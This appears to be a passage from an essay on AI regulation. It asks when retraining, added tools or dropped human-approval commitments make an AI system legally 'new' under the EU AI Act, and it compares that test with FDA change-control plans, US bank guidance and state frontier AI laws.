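Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians believe it is substantially different and needs a new assessment. By Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned the changes and the overall level of trustworthiness had not fallen.

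Under this criterion, the helpdesk assistant becomes a new system at change 4, when its function expands from answering questions to altering accounts. It becomes a new system again at change 6, when its function stays the same but the team drops a commitment to human approval. Applying the criterion is close to comparing the assistant with its approved baseline. It can also be used for systems outside the high-risk categories, though it has no legal force for them.

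Taken literally, the requirement that a system's level of trustworthiness stay unchanged is too strict, since even an improvement would make it a different system. The requirement also depends on measuring trustworthiness at two dates, which is difficult for the drifting agents that worry Nannini and colleagues. Ferrario gives a clearer account of what the company should compare, but the company would still need snapshots and tests to do so.

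Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether evidence about one copy of a system applies to another. If two offices run the same ranking assistant but each copy has built up different memories, a company should not assume that evidence about one applies to the other.

Even a clearly lawful change can cause trouble. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different result. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience out of date. A manager who spent a year learning which of the assistant's rankings to question might keep questioning the same kinds after the supplier changes the model.

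Ferrario and Hatherley propose different notification thresholds for different groups, so that users are not overwhelmed by notices of every update or left relying on old habits because they heard of none. For instance, the company's engineers might see every change, while managers receive a notice only if an update moves more than 5% of employees on or off the shortlist. The right threshold would depend on how much a wrong ranking matters. These notices would supplement the legal test by covering changes that do not require a new assessment.

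### Medical devices, banks and US state laws

US medical device regulation also allows planned changes. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) framework, in which a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. The plan states which model changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. This resembles the exemption in Article 43(4) and similarly lets reviewers compare a later change with a written plan.

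The FDA's 2017 guidance on changes to cleared devices advises manufacturers to compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version, so that a series of small changes counts as a whole. Of the regimes considered here, this comes closest to measuring change from the last approved version. The EU test similarly refers to the initial assessment but leaves more to interpretation, and neither regime would cover an ordinary IT helpdesk.

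On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on managing model risk. Akhtyamov reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these kinds. Until they issue something further, a bank that adds tools to an assistant has no specific guidance from them on when the changed system needs fresh approval.

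The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers of the most advanced models, so they would not require the helpdesk team to get new approval for any of its changes.
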